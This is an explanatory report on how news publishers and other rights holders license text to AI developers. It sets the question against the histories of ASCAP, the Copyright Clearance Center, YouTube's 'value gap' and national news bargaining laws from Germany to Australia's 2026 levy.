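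Anthropic's deal with the AP is the best evidence that AI developers are paying for services. In August 2026, media executives said Anthropic believed fair use covered its use of publishers' work and had no plans to license any. Three months later it paid the AP for polling data, which copyright doesn't protect and which many websites repeat within minutes. Anthropic was presumably paying to get the numbers quickly, in a tidy format and from a source that users trust. But this is a single deal of unknown size, and the AP is unusual in earning most of its revenue from licensing.

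Reddit's high income also supports the service explanation, because Reddit sells access rather than copyright. But developers will pay for access only if they can't easily get the same text for free. People Inc. blocks every bot it hasn't permitted, and its executive considers blocking essential to a licensing market. The service and scraping explanations therefore overlap, because a feed that saves a developer trouble is worth more when the publisher makes scraping harder.

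If AI developers paid only for services, a publisher could leave its website open to every crawler and still charge as much for its feed. If scraping also affected the price, open sites would get less than blocked sites of the same size and quality. Too few prices have been reported to make that comparison. The AP comes closest to an open site, since its customers post its stories all over the web. It has sold to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but the prices are secret.

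### Before and after the rulings of 2025

If AI developers' fear of losing in court had been keeping the price of training licenses high, prices should have fallen after the Anthropic and Meta rulings of June 2025.

News Corp provides the only before-and-after comparison in the table. It agreed to about $50 million a year from OpenAI in May 2024 and up to $50 million a year from Meta in March 2026. The amounts are similar, but the terms differ. OpenAI's contract covers Australian newspapers, while Meta's covers archives from American and British titles as well as new articles. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list the OpenAI deal as exclusive, which would normally raise its price, although the later deal with Meta suggests that any exclusivity is narrow. The price of training rights could have fallen by half, and outsiders would not be able to tell if the price of live news had risen enough to offset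 it.

Books would be a cleaner test, because developers want them mostly for training. HarperCollins's price of $5,000 per title dates from before the rulings. Open Data Labs' *Major AI Training Data Deals* lists a 2025 deal by Johns Hopkins University Press at the same price. The press saw the deal partly as a defense, telling its authors that a license would give it legal protection against scraping and piracy. The prices may match only because the second publisher copied the first. Both are still far above the roughly $30 it costs to buy and scan a printed book, which suggests that developers highly value legal certainty or clean files.

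MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (June 2026) reported that Google was seeking wider rights from publishers, including the right to train its models on their content. Google would have less reason to seek training rights if it were sure that fair use already covered training.

The deals of October and November 2026 came within weeks of the Third Circuit's ruling against Ross, but that is weak evidence that the ruling prompted them. Negotiations can take months, and the buyers had other reasons to sign. Meta, for example, was launching its assistant Muse in Britain, where people would ask it about British news.

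### A few large buyers

Publishers face only a handful of large AI developers, but the number is growing. OpenAI was the buyer in 53% of the first 34 deals that Kelly tracked. By June 2026 its share had fallen to 24 of 91, or 26%. If monopsony power were the main reason for low prices, prices should have risen as Meta, Amazon and others started buying. News Corp got no more from Meta than from OpenAI, but one publisher is weak evidence.

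Text also differs from labor and crops, the usual examples of monopsony, because a newspaper can sell the same articles to OpenAI, Meta and every other developer.

Monopsony power is more convincing as an explanation for low prices where publishers are close substitutes. In the running example, a license costs the publisher 10 in lost readers and sells for 55 when scraping is impossible. If the developer wants only one newspaper per country and two are equally good, each will undercut the other until the price is barely above 10. The scraping formula gives the same price for a publisher that can't sue, so an outsider who saw a contract at 10 couldn't tell whether monopsony power or scraping explained it.

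Publishers could avoid undercutting one another by negotiating together. Dotdash Meredith's parent company tried to form a coalition, but the effort collapsed because of what Axios, quoted by CJR, called "conflicting business incentives within the industry".

### Why nobody can measure the effect yet

To measure scraping's effect on price, a researcher would have to know what the same license would cost if scraping were impossible. The signed deals can't show this, partly because scraping affects which deals get signed.

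Kelly's average of $24 million per publisher, from his first 34 deals, counts only publishers that signed, so it could rise even if scraping hurt every publisher. Suppose that without scraping, one large publisher could charge $20 million for a license and ten small ones could charge $20,000 each. The average price would be about $1.8 million. Now suppose scraping lowers the large publisher's price to $15 million and makes the small licenses worth less than a lawyer's time, so the small publishers sign nothing. Every publisher is worse off, but the average price of a signed license is now $15 million, about eight times what it was.

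The deals are also hard to assess because developers have reasons to keep them secret. A developer that admits to paying one publisher well invites others to ask for the same, and a license may count against its fair use defense. Weinberg is confident that developers' lawyers protect that defense by drafting the contracts as payments for access rather than for the right to train. The stated purpose of a payment is therefore weak evidence of its real purpose. Publishers' accounts don't help much either. People Inc. reported $52.7 million in quarterly revenue from "licensing and other", a category that includes revenue from both Meta and Apple News.

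Better disclosure would list the prices for training and live access separately, along with how long the license lasts, how much text it covers and whether it settles claims for past copying. It would also include rejected offers, which matter as much as signed contracts. Companies could confidentially give this information to a competition authority, which could publish averages for groups of similar publishers.

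With such data, the coming decision in the New York Times case could serve as a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for only some parties. Suppose the ruling cuts the expected damages of a publisher that can afford to sue from 20 to 10. Under the scraping formula in the earlier example, that publisher's price would fall from 30 to 20, while the price for a publisher that could never sue would stay at 10. Under the other three explanations, there is no reason to expect the gap between large and small publishers to narrow after a ruling. The researcher would have to look at new contracts and renewals, since existing deals can have fixed terms, such as News Corp's with OpenAI, which runs until 2029.

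Cloudflare may have created another natural experiment when it began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers in July 2025. Websites that joined in June are probably similar in most other ways to those that joined in July. If the July group has earned more since then from licenses or from charging bots, blocking is the likely reason. Most of these sites are small, and owners can change the setting, so the result would reveal little about a large publisher like News Corp.

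Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also want controlled experiments on how data affects a model's performance, because developers don't publish what they train on or what it earns them. For live news, a developer could run one fairly cheaply by turning off a newspaper's feed for a random sample of users and counting how many of them complain, ask again or leave. Only the developer would then know what the feed is worth to it.

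## How did earlier collective rights organizations get users to pay?

Songwriters and scientific journals once had the same problem that many news publishers have now. Users could take their work without paying and had little reason to fear a lawsuit. Both groups eventually got paid through collective rights organizations, but most users signed up only once it became riskier to go without a license. A 1917 Supreme Court ruling raised that risk for users of songs, and a 1994 appeals court ruling raised it for users of journals. In 1941, radio stations found other music to play and cut the rate they paid songwriters by about half.

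### Songs in restaurants

Since 1897, American law has given the owner of a song the exclusive right to perform it publicly for profit. At first this right was hard to enforce. A restaurant could buy the sheet music once and have its band play the song every night. No songwriter could check thousands of restaurants or afford to sue many of them.

In 1914 the composer Victor Herbert and a handful of others founded the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP). According to Ingram's *The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP)*, it began with about 100 members, hired people to monitor performances, and licensed only its whole catalog. This all-or-nothing license made it harder for a restaurant to go without one, because its band could easily replace one songwriter's work but would struggle to replace every member's songs at once. Detecting unlicensed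 performances also became cheaper, because one inspector could listen for all the members' songs in a single evening.

The catalog was still worth little if restaurants could expect to win in court. Herbert sued Shanley's, a Broadway restaurant where professional singers performed his song "Sweethearts". Two lower courts ruled for the restaurant because it didn't charge admission to hear the music. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in *Herbert v. Shanley Co* (1917). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote, "If music did not pay it would be given up," reasoning that diners paid for the music as part of the meal.

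Suppose music brought a restaurant an extra $20 a week. Before the ruling, the restaurant could keep nearly all of that without a license, so it had little reason to pay. After the ruling, it could expect to lose a lawsuit, so it had to buy a license or stop playing music. An equal split of the gains would then give ASCAP $10 a week. At the end of ASCAP's first year, before the ruling, 85 hotels were already paying $8.23 a week, presumably to avoid the legal risk.

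Restaurants and hotels had threatened to stop playing music. As Holmes's remark implies, this threat was credible only if the fee was more than the music earned them. The fee was about $8 a week, and the music probably earned them more than that.

Movie theaters, which used live music to accompany silent films, resisted in a more organized way. They began a national boycott of ASCAP in 1917, and in 1922 they tried to set up a rival organization, but they couldn't persuade music publishers to support it. ASCAP won important lawsuits against theaters. Its legal expenses in 1921–22 exceeded $40,000, which was more than a tenth of what it billed in 1922 and more than any single songwriter could have paid.

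The table shows how ASCAP's income grew. The figures come from Ingram, except those for 1932, which come from the trade magazine Broadcasting.

| Year | ASCAP's annual income | Main payers |
|---|---|---|
| End of first year | About $36,000, if hotels were the only payers | 85 hotels |
| 1922 | About $380,000 | Movie theaters (two thirds) |
| 1932 | About $2 million | Radio ($900,000) and movie theaters ($700,000) |
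| 1940 | $7.3 million | Radio ($4 million) |

Much of this growth came from the rise of movies and radio, which would have happened without ASCAP. But the legal right to refuse let songwriters share in it.

### The year radio did without ASCAP

Radio stations were easy to monitor, since anyone with a receiver could hear what they played. They fought ASCAP in court and lost. From 1932, ASCAP sold them only blanket licenses, for 5% of their advertising revenue. A station owed the same amount whether it played one ASCAP song a day or a hundred, so it could pay less only by dropping ASCAP's music entirely.

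Radio stations could do without ASCAP's music only if they had something else to play. In 1939 broadcasters founded their own licensing organization, Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI), and began building a catalog of music from songwriters and publishers outside ASCAP. When ASCAP's contracts with radio came up for renewal, it asked the national networks for 7.5% of revenue, according to Time's *Radio* (1941). The networks and most stations refused. On January 1, 1941, more than a million songs disappeared from their programs, according to Radio World's *This Boycott Changed American Music*. In a letter to listeners, NAB (1941), the broadcasters' trade association, said they could still play almost 600,000 selections.

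Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on the disagreement point. Suppose a station would earn $100,000 a year with ASCAP's music and $60,000 without any popular music. The gains from a license are $40,000, and an equal split gives ASCAP a fee of $20,000. If BMI's catalog lets the station earn $90,000 without ASCAP, the gains fall to $10,000 and the fee to $5,000, even though ASCAP's songs are as good as before. Stations could play BMI's music while they continued to negotiate with ASCAP, so it was more than an outside option.

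The boycott seems to have cost ASCAP much more than it cost the stations. ASCAP lost most of its radio income, which had been more than half of its total. Broadcasting (1942) reported estimates by Carl Haverlin, a BMI executive, that radio had paid ASCAP $5.2 million in 1940 and would have paid $6.6 million in 1941 at the old rate. Since the fee was a percentage of revenue, this implies that stations' revenue rose by about 27% in the year of the boycott. Revenue might have risen more with ASCAP's music, but listeners evidently didn't stop listening in large numbers.

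The broadcasters' alliance was also fragile. In May 1941 the Mutual network agreed to pay ASCAP 3% for four years and 3.5% after that. Of its 169 member stations, 86 voted for the deal, one more than it needed. Mutual gained an advantage over the other networks, which still couldn't play ASCAP's songs. They held out for several more months and settled for rates of 2.25% to 2.75%.

Haverlin estimated that the contracts signed by May 1942 would bring ASCAP about $2.5 million a year from radio and BMI about $1.5 million, so stations would pay the two organizations together 23% less than they had paid ASCAP alone. BMI had an interest in making its victory look large, and other estimates of ASCAP's radio income in 1940 are lower, at $4 million to $4.75 million. But even on the lowest estimate, ASCAP's radio income fell by more than a third.

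### How antitrust law restrained ASCAP

BMI and a federal lawsuit both weakened ASCAP's position. In 1941 the government sued ASCAP, arguing that the blanket license was an illegal restraint of trade and that ASCAP charged arbitrary prices. ASCAP settled by accepting a consent decree, a court order that both sides agree to. Among other things, ASCAP had to offer licenses for individual programs, so a station could save money by using its music on only some programs. Because the decree and the boycott came in the same year, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to the lower rates.

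A revised decree in 1950 preserved ASCAP members' right to license their songs directly and required ASCAP to grant a license to anyone who applied in writing. If ASCAP and the applicant couldn't agree on a fee within 60 days, the applicant could ask a federal court, known in the industry as the rate court, to set a reasonable one. ASCAP then had to prove that its price was reasonable.

The rate court gave both sides a new disagreement point. If they expect the court to set a fee of $10,000, and going to court would cost each of them $1,000, they will settle for between $9,000 and $11,000. Neither ASCAP's threat to withhold its music nor the station's threat to boycott it can move the fee outside that range. The music's value to the station affects the fee only if the judge considers it. This arrangement is close to a liability rule, although songwriters had started with a property rule and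 had pooled their rights by choice.

The television network CBS later challenged the blanket license. It argued that thousands of competing songwriters were fixing prices when they sold their work through ASCAP or BMI for a single fee. An appeals court agreed that this was automatically illegal. In *BMI v. CBS* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one and sent the case back to examine more closely how the license affected competition.

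The majority reasoned mainly that a blanket license is a different product from a collection of separate licenses. It gives a user immediate access to millions of songs and protection from lawsuits over any of them, which no individual songwriter could offer. Thousands of users and thousands of owners could not have negotiated one song at a time. The justices also gave weight to the consent decree and to the finding that CBS could have licensed songs directly from their owners.

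In Broadcast Music v. CBS, the Supreme Court was less sure that a television network needed a blanket license than that a nightclub did. There were only three national networks, and each was large enough to negotiate with many copyright owners. The biggest AI developers resemble CBS more than a nightclub, so an American organization of publishers couldn't assume that the decision would protect it from antitrust claims.

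ASCAP and BMI still operate under decrees from 1941. The decrees have lasted through fifteen presidential administrations (CPI Antitrust Chronicle, 2023).

### Photocopies of journal articles

Photocopying was much harder to detect than music being played. A company could subscribe to a scientific journal once and copy the articles for its whole staff without the publisher knowing. When Congress revised copyright law in 1976, committees of both houses recommended a clearinghouse where users could easily get permission to copy. The Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), a nonprofit organization founded by publishers, authors and users, opened in January 1978.

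The Copyright Clearance Center's (CCC) first payment system failed. Each journal printed a fee per page, and companies were supposed to count their own copies and send in the money. Wasoff, Seeley and Rich (2020) recall in *Creating Solutions Together* that so few publishers and companies took part that the cost of running the system threatened CCC's survival. CCC then introduced an annual license that covered a whole catalog for one fee, calculated by multiplying each publisher's own price by a statistical estimate of how many copies companies made. CCC no longer had to detect every copy, and because publishers still set their own prices, the license also reduced the antitrust risk.

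Many companies still didn't sign. Nobody could see their copying, no publisher had sued, and they believed fair use protected them. Expected damages were close to zero, so a license was worth only the convenience it added.

Publishers therefore brought a test case against Texaco, an oil company. Copyright Clearance Center's *History of CCC and Relevance to the Texaco Case* describes how Texaco's library usually bought one subscription to each journal and circulated each issue among its scientists, who photocopied the articles they wanted. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that this photocopying was not fair use.

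The judges relied on the license fees that the journals had lost, as they were not convinced that Texaco's copying had lost the journals many subscriptions. Texaco objected that this was circular, because an owner can always say that a user should have paid for a license, so no use would ever be fair if lost fees counted as harm. The judges replied that copying without permission is harder to excuse when users have an easy way to pay than when they don't. CCC had created a working market in licenses for articles. The judges added that the existence of a market could not settle the question by itself, and they also held it against Texaco that it had copied whole articles without adding anything to them.

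After CCC's license helped publishers win the case, the ruling helped CCC sell licenses. Texaco paid a substantial settlement and had to take a CCC license for several years. By 2020, according to Wasoff and colleagues, 76 of the 100 largest American companies had CCC licenses, and more than 50,000 organizations operated under them.

R. Bruce Rich, who wrote this part of their history, was CCC's lawyer and sat on its board, so he may overstate how much the case mattered. The trial court found in 1992 that many major corporations already subscribed to CCC's licenses. Still, corporate lawyers plausibly took CCC's offer more seriously after Texaco lost.

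The judges in *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco Inc.* also disagreed with one another. The majority thought one scientist had copied articles mainly to build a personal archive, and based this partly on the fact that he had never used five of them. The dissent saw keeping an article for later as part of research. AI developers could make a similar argument about the copies they make to train a model.

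### Do strong rights lead owners to license together?

In *Contracting into liability rules*, the legal scholar Robert Merges (1996) drew on organizations like ASCAP to argue that owners with strong individual rights will build their own licensing organizations where separate negotiations cost too much. Each owner gives up the right to refuse individual users in exchange for a share of the income. The owners thereby move by contract from a property rule to a liability rule, but their own organization sets the price.

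If Merges is right, lawmakers should be slow to impose a compulsory license. Owners with a right to refuse can trade it away when that is worthwhile, but if a legislature sets the wrong price, the owners may be stuck with it.

Mark Lemley, who co-wrote the work on patent holdup, disputes this contrast. In *Contracting Around Liability Rules* (2012), he argues that owners and users can also bargain their way out of a bad liability rule. García's *Super-Statutory Contracting* gives examples of copyright deals in which owners subject to an official license negotiated more protection than the law gave them. A music service that is entitled to a song at the official rate, for example, might pay extra to get it a week before its competitors. But owners can bargain for more than the official rate only if they have something else to offer, and a small publisher whose archive developers have already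 copied may have nothing else to offer.

A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, disagrees with the focus of both sides in this debate. The reviewer thinks lawmakers should choose between the two rules mainly by how each affects people's incentives to invest in new work, and only secondarily by how easily the parties can renegotiate later.

The history of ASCAP and CCC supports only part of Merges's thesis, his claim that owners will pool their rights voluntarily. Even so, songwriters had an exclusive right for 17 years before they founded ASCAP, and publishers founded CCC after Congress prompted them. The government also restrained ASCAP once it became powerful, and after 1950 a court could set its fees. Merges's argument explains why owners would join an organization better than why users would pay one, since many users waited to pay until a court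 told them they had to.

Selection bias is also a problem, because organizations that succeeded are easier to study than those that never got started, such as the coalition of news publishers that Dotdash Meredith's parent company tried to form. A list of successes can't show how often strong rights lead to collective licensing.

Members and nonmembers may not benefit equally either. Ingram reports that ASCAP kept many jazz and country musicians out, and paid them less when it admitted them. Because a station with a blanket license had already paid for ASCAP's songs, it had little reason to pay for anyone else's. A small newspaper left out of a publishers' organization could likewise struggle to sell licenses to AI developers that had already paid the organization.

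### Piracy, YouTube and the "value gap"

Online piracy gave music listeners a much better alternative to paying. Napster, a music file-sharing service, launched in 1999 and reached 80 million users before it shut down in 2001. Vázquez (2025) recalls in *Could AI music be the industry's next Napster moment?* that record companies filed thousands of lawsuits against individuals. One woman had to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs. But even if record companies had sued one listener in 10,000 and won that much every time, each listener's expected cost would have been only about $22.

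In Vázquez's account, a better product persuaded people to pay. Apple sold songs for 99 cents each through an easy-to-use store, and later Spotify offered a huge library for a subscription. Streaming now brings in most of the industry's revenue. Lawsuits probably helped by closing the most convenient free services. Piracy still limited what legal stores could charge. If a listener values a legal copy of a song at $2 and a pirated copy, given its risks and inconvenience, at $1.20, a legal store can charge at most 80 cents.

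Record companies make a related complaint about YouTube. Under a 1998 American law, a website generally doesn't owe damages for what its users upload if it meets certain conditions, including removing infringing material when the owner complains. A record company that turned down YouTube's terms could make YouTube remove its songs, but users might soon upload them again. The companies say this forced them to accept low fees, and they call the shortfall the "value gap".

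The argument makes sense in theory. Suppose a record company's songs would earn YouTube $100 with a license. If YouTube could not use the songs without a license, splitting the gains equally would give a fee of $50. But if user uploads would still earn YouTube $60 without a license, and the record company would spend $5 on complaints, the gains from agreement fall to $45 and the fee falls to $17.50.

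The size of the effect is much harder to show. IFPI, the international record industry association, estimated that Spotify paid record companies about $20 per user in 2015 and YouTube less than $1. But YouTube would have paid less per user even without legal protection, because many Spotify users paid for subscriptions, while YouTube earned most of its money from advertising and many of its users watched little music.

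YouTube had also built Content ID, which recognizes copyrighted recordings in uploaded videos and lets their owners block the videos or collect advertising revenue from them. In the example, if such a system cut YouTube's earnings from unlicensed uploads from $60 to $10 and the cost of complaints to zero, the fee would rise from $17.50 to $45. The legal rule therefore did much less harm to a record company with access to good detection.

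Many owners chose to collect advertising revenue instead of blocking videos. YouTube can point to this as evidence that the owners benefited from the uploads. It doesn't show that they were paid a fair price, since they might have accepted a small payment because they couldn't get more.

A change in the law could provide better evidence. In 2019 the European Union made large video platforms liable for unlicensed uploads unless they made their best efforts to get permission and to keep unlicensed works off their sites. If the value gap was large, license fees should have risen in Europe compared with the United States. But most of the contracts are secret, as they are for news.

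### Which of these conditions do AI licenses lack?

In both earlier examples, rights owners pooled their works before they won in court. Songwriters founded ASCAP three years before the Shanley ruling, and CCC opened 16 years before the Texaco decision. Publishers therefore don't need to wait for a favorable ruling to organize, though they may not earn much until they get one. RSL Collective is at a similar early stage. It was offering AI companies a blanket license before its licensing plan was active.

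American publishers have no court victory as broad as Shanley. That decision covered almost every restaurant with a band, but judges have disagreed about AI training and have treated pirated copies differently from purchased ones. In *Collective Management*, a paper published by CCC, Gervais and Finlay (2026) expect courts around the world to keep issuing conflicting rulings for the foreseeable future. They acknowledge that the scope of fair use affects what a license is worth.

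The Texaco decision may also help publishers less than they hope. In 2025 both Judge Alsup and Judge Chhabria refused to count lost fees for training licenses as market harm, even though licensing deals for AI training are now common enough to look like a working market. The two judges thought training served a very different purpose from reading, whereas Texaco's copies served the same purpose as extra subscriptions. The decision is more likely to help publishers against a chatbot that reproduces much of an article for someone who would otherwise have read it.

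In *Licensing of Text for Generative AI*, Smith (2025), general counsel of a news publishers' trade association, blames the current difficulties on uncertainty in a new market. She doubts that licensing professional text at scale is inherently hard. CCC's early years partly support her, since many companies stayed away while the law was unclear, but those years also suggest that the uncertainty could last a long time.

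Training on articles is harder to detect than playing a song in a restaurant, because nobody can tell from most of a chatbot's answers which articles its developer used. Vázquez considers this the main difference from Napster, where each song remained identifiable. Retrieval is easier to detect than training because a crawler's visits appear in the publisher's server records and the chatbot's answer often links to the article.

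CCC, however, did not need to detect individual copies. Once it knew that a company did a lot of copying, it could charge a flat fee based on estimates. Publishers could do the same with AI developers, who are few and well known. Priest (2021), in *The Future of Music Copyright Collectives in the Digital Streaming Age*, makes a similar point about streaming, where a handful of large services have replaced thousands of radio stations and nightclubs as the most valuable customers. These services can automatically track what they play and deal with a huge number of owners. This makes it easier to collect payment, but it also weakens the argument that owners need a collective organization.

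No publishers' organization has a catalog as hard to replace as ASCAP's was before 1939. An AI developer that loses access to one group of newspapers can get the same facts from others, much as radio stations turned to BMI. ASCAP also had leverage because each performance was a new use of the song, so a restaurant needed permission again every night. Publishers have similar leverage over AI developers when they supply live news, but not when developers have already copied their archives.

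## What happened when news publishers bargained with search and social media companies?

News publishers asked platforms (here, companies that run search engines or social networks) for money before they asked AI developers. Since 2013, lawmakers in Germany, Spain, France, Australia and Canada have tried to help the publishers. Publishers got little where a platform could drop their news without losing much, and more where the law made it expensive to refuse a deal.

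These disputes were about links, which usually come with a headline and a short extract. Unlike a scraped copy, a link sends readers to the publisher. Suppose a newspaper's links earn a platform $10,000 a year in advertising and earn the newspaper $40,000 from the readers who click on them. The gains from agreement are $50,000, so with equal bargaining weights each side should end up with $25,000, which would require the newspaper to pay the platform $15,000. Google doesn't charge for ordinary search listings, but a newspaper that needs the link more than the platform does lacks the bargaining power to charge for it.

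| Country and year of the law | Rule | Platform without a deal | Publishers without a deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2013 | Publishers may charge for extracts or waive the fee | Shows fewer extracts | Lose readers to publishers that waive the fee | Free permission for Google |
| Spain, 2014 | News aggregators must pay a fee that publishers can't waive | Closes its news service | Lose some readers, mostly at small publishers | No payment, and no Google News until 2022 |
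| France, 2019 | Google must negotiate, and keep showing articles meanwhile | Risks a fine | Keep their readers | $76 million over three years for one group of publishers |
| Australia, 2021 | The government can impose arbitration | Pays what the arbitrator picks, or drops news | Get what the arbitrator picks, or lose readers | About A$200 million a year at first |
| Canada, 2023 | Arbitration as a last resort | Pays what the arbitrator picks, or drops news | Get what the arbitrator picks, or lose readers | C$100 million a year from Google, nothing from Meta |

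### A fee that publishers could waive, and one they couldn't

The German law let publishers charge search engines and news aggregators for extracts. VG Media, which represented many German publishers, asked Google to pay. In October 2014 Google said it would show only the publishers' headlines, and VG Media's members then let it use extracts for free. Axel Springer, the largest of them, refused permission for four of its websites. After two weeks it said that visits from Google's search results had fallen by about 40% and visits from Google News by about 80%, and it let Google use extracts from those sites for free too.

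Google could hold out because it still had extracts from other publishers. A reader who saw one newspaper's bare headline next to a competitor's extract and photograph could click on the competitor, so Google lost very little.

The law also hurt Google's smaller rivals. *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (Athey, Mobius and Pal, 2021) reports that VG Media's members gave no aggregator except Google a free license, and that several German aggregators scaled down or closed. Google now pays VG Media's successor, Corint Media, under a later law, but only $3.38 million a year in an interim agreement.

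Spain tried to prevent the same outcome by barring publishers from waiving the fee, so that none could undercut the others. Google closed the Spanish edition of Google News in December 2014 and reopened it in 2022, after Spain let publishers negotiate for themselves. Google Search kept linking to Spanish newspapers throughout. According to the *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content* (2025) by Liu, Google's director of economics, closing Google News cost the company little because the service earns no advertising revenue.

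To measure what publishers lost from the closure, Athey and colleagues used browsing records from more than 100,000 Spaniards who used Microsoft products and had agreed to share their data. They matched each Google News user with a non-user who read the same kinds of news after the closure. Before the closure, the Google News users had read more than their matches. The economists concluded that losing the service cut these users' news reading by about 20%, including views of the Google News page itself, and their page views on publishers' sites by 10%.

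Small publishers suffered most of this loss. Large ones had fewer article views but more visits to their home pages, and their total traffic didn't change significantly. A large Spanish newspaper therefore risked much less than a small one by insisting on a fee.

Calzada and Gil's *What Do News Aggregators Do?* found that daily visits to Spanish news outlets fell by 8% to 14% after Google News closed in Spain. Athey and colleagues treat this as confirmation of their own result. But the figure covers all visits, including those by people who never used Google News, so it should be smaller than the effect on Google News users alone. Both studies found that publishers lost readers, while the service Google closed had carried no ads.

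### France makes refusal expensive

A 2019 European directive gave press publishers the right to charge for longer extracts, while links and very short extracts stayed free. France was the first country to adopt it. Google responded as it had in Germany, by showing extracts only from publishers that let it do so for free, and most French publishers agreed.

In April 2020 the French competition authority ordered Google to negotiate in good faith and not to change how it displayed publishers' articles during the talks. This removed the threat that had worked in Germany, because publishers would keep their readers even if the talks stalled, while Google risked a fine.

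According to *Paying for News* (Holder, Mateen and colleagues, 2023), Google reportedly agreed in early 2021 to pay a group of 121 publications $22 million a year for three years, plus $10 million for a promise not to sue. The smallest publications would get about $14,000 a year and the largest up to $1.3 million. Le Monde, Le Figaro and Libération separately negotiated about $3.6 million a year each.

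That July, the authority fined Google €500 million for failing to negotiate in good faith, more than seven times the value of the group's deal. A company that faced even a 20% chance of such a fine would pay up to €100 million to avoid it, even if the articles were worth little to the company. In March 2024, the authority fined Google another €250 million, partly because the company had trained its chatbot on publishers' articles without telling them.

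### Final-offer arbitration in Australia

Australia's parliament passed its News Media Bargaining Code on February 25, 2021, according to Reuters' *Australian parliament passes news media bargaining code* (2021). If a platform and a publisher couldn't agree, the government could send them to final-offer arbitration, in which each side submits one figure and the arbitrator has to pick one of the two. Americans call this baseball arbitration because baseball teams and players use it to settle salaries.

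An ordinary arbitrator may split the difference, which encourages both sides to exaggerate. Exaggeration is risky in final-offer arbitration because the arbitrator must choose one side's offer. If the arbitrator thinks A$30 million is fair, a publisher that asks for A$50 million will lose to a platform that offers A$20 million, because the platform's offer is closer. The publisher would have won if it had asked for A$38 million.

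The two figures can still be far apart when nobody knows what the arbitrator will consider fair. Suppose both sides think the fair amount is equally likely to be anywhere between A$20 million and A$40 million. The publisher then does best by asking for A$40 million and the platform by offering A$20 million, and each has an even chance of winning. If the publisher asked for A$44 million instead, it would win only 40% of the time and get A$29.6 million on average instead of A$30 million.

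The publisher and the platform may settle without the arbitrator. If both expect an average award of A$30 million and a hearing would cost each of them A$2 million, the publisher will accept anything above A$28 million and the platform will pay up to A$32 million. Settling also spares both the risk of losing outright. Holder and colleagues think the option of arbitration also helps small publishers, because a rich company can't wear them down by dragging out the talks.

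A platform could still avoid paying by removing news. If carrying news were worth only A$10 million to a platform, it would drop the news rather than pay A$30 million. Google threatened to withdraw its whole search engine from Australia, but the threat was hard to believe because it would have cost Google all its search revenue there. Meta, then named Facebook, only had to remove news, which it did for six days in February 2021. It restored the news after the government agreed to consider a platform's existing deals before applying the code to that platform.

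Google and Meta then signed deals with publishers, and the government never applied the code to either company, so no dispute went to arbitration. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) puts the number of agreements at around 36, one of which covered 24 small publishers. Holder and colleagues cite an estimate that the two companies together paid about A$200 million a year. Seven West Media and Nine Entertainment each got around A$30 million a year from Google, while Junkee Media, a small publisher for young readers, reportedly got A$1 million.

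Many of these deals didn't last. In 2024 Meta announced it wouldn't renew its agreements, according to The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy*, while Google renewed many of its own. By then Meta had shown it was willing to do without news, because it was already doing so in Canada.

### Meta leaves and Google pays in Canada

Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, let news outlets bargain together and provided for arbitration as a last resort. It applied only to platforms that made news available. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram that August, and the block was still in place three years later.

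Google had said it would remove news in Canada too. In November 2023 it instead agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, to a single organization that divides the money among news outlets. In return, Canada exempted Google from bargaining with outlets individually. Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer had estimated that platforms would pay C$329 million a year in total, so publishers got less than a third of that.

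Researchers at McGill University and the University of Toronto estimated that Canadian news outlets lost 85% of their engagement (likes, comments and shares) on Facebook and Instagram in the first year of the block. This figure doesn't measure lost revenue, but some outlets depended on Facebook for much of their audience. Another McGill study, cited by the journalism site Poynter (2024), found that traffic fell more at small digital-only publishers than at large ones, much as in Spain.

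Meta seems to have lost little. Estimates by data companies showed no clear drop in Canadians' use of Facebook. News had never been a large part of what they did there, and it accounted for 5.3% of interactions in a sample of 30,000 Canadian Facebook posts. Meta's disagreement payoff was therefore almost as good as a free license would have been, and far better than paying an arbitrator's award.

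### Australia taxes platforms that make no deals

In August 2026 Australia adopted the News Bargaining Incentive. Platforms could escape the 2021 code by withdrawing news, which the Australian Government's *Support for Australian journalism passes parliament* calls a loophole. The new law closes it with a charge that applies whether or not a platform carries news (Stan, 2026, *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*).

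Australia's levy on tech companies rose twice before the law passed, from 2.25% to 2.5% and then to 2.75% of a platform's Australian advertising revenue, according to Fahey in *Australia passes law to levy tech giants that fail to pay*. The government expects the levy to raise up to $215 million a year, according to Maguire (2026) in *Australian parliament approves $215m tax on Big Tech to fund news*.

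According to KPMG's *Australia* (2026), a platform can reduce the charge by paying news groups. Each dollar it pays to a large group cancels A$1.50 of the charge, and each dollar it pays to a small or medium-sized one cancels A$2. The platform must make deals with at least eight groups, and payments to any one group can cancel at most a quarter of the charge.

A platform with A$1 billion in relevant revenue would owe a charge of A$27.5 million. It could cancel the whole charge by paying A$18.3 million to large news groups or A$13.8 million to small ones. The Australian Taxation Office's *News bargaining incentive* states that the charge isn't deductible from corporate income tax. Payments to publishers normally would be, so deals may save the platform even more.

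The law changes both sides' disagreement points. A platform that refuses to deal must pay more than one that signs, even if news is worth nothing to it. The government gives the money from the charge to the news industry, so in this example the industry would get A$27.5 million if the platform refused and might get only A$18.3 million if it signed. An individual publisher would compare the platform's offer with its own share of the fund. UTS expects the deals to go mainly to larger media companies, and the fund and government grants to help smaller ones.

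Publishers also have to compete to be one of the eight, and a platform can make them bid against each other as long as it has enough of them to choose from. Only deals finalized before the end of a platform's financial reporting period count for that period. It is too early to say how many deals the charge will produce.

The charge will hardly affect most AI developers. It applies to social media and search services with more than A$250 million in Australian advertising revenue. According to KPMG, the law covers a search engine that uses AI to summarize its results, but not a stand-alone AI service that answers without searching the internet.

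### What do Google and Meta owe American publishers?

Holder and colleagues used bargaining theory to estimate that the two companies would owe US publishers $11.9 billion to $13.9 billion a year if Congress passed a similar law.

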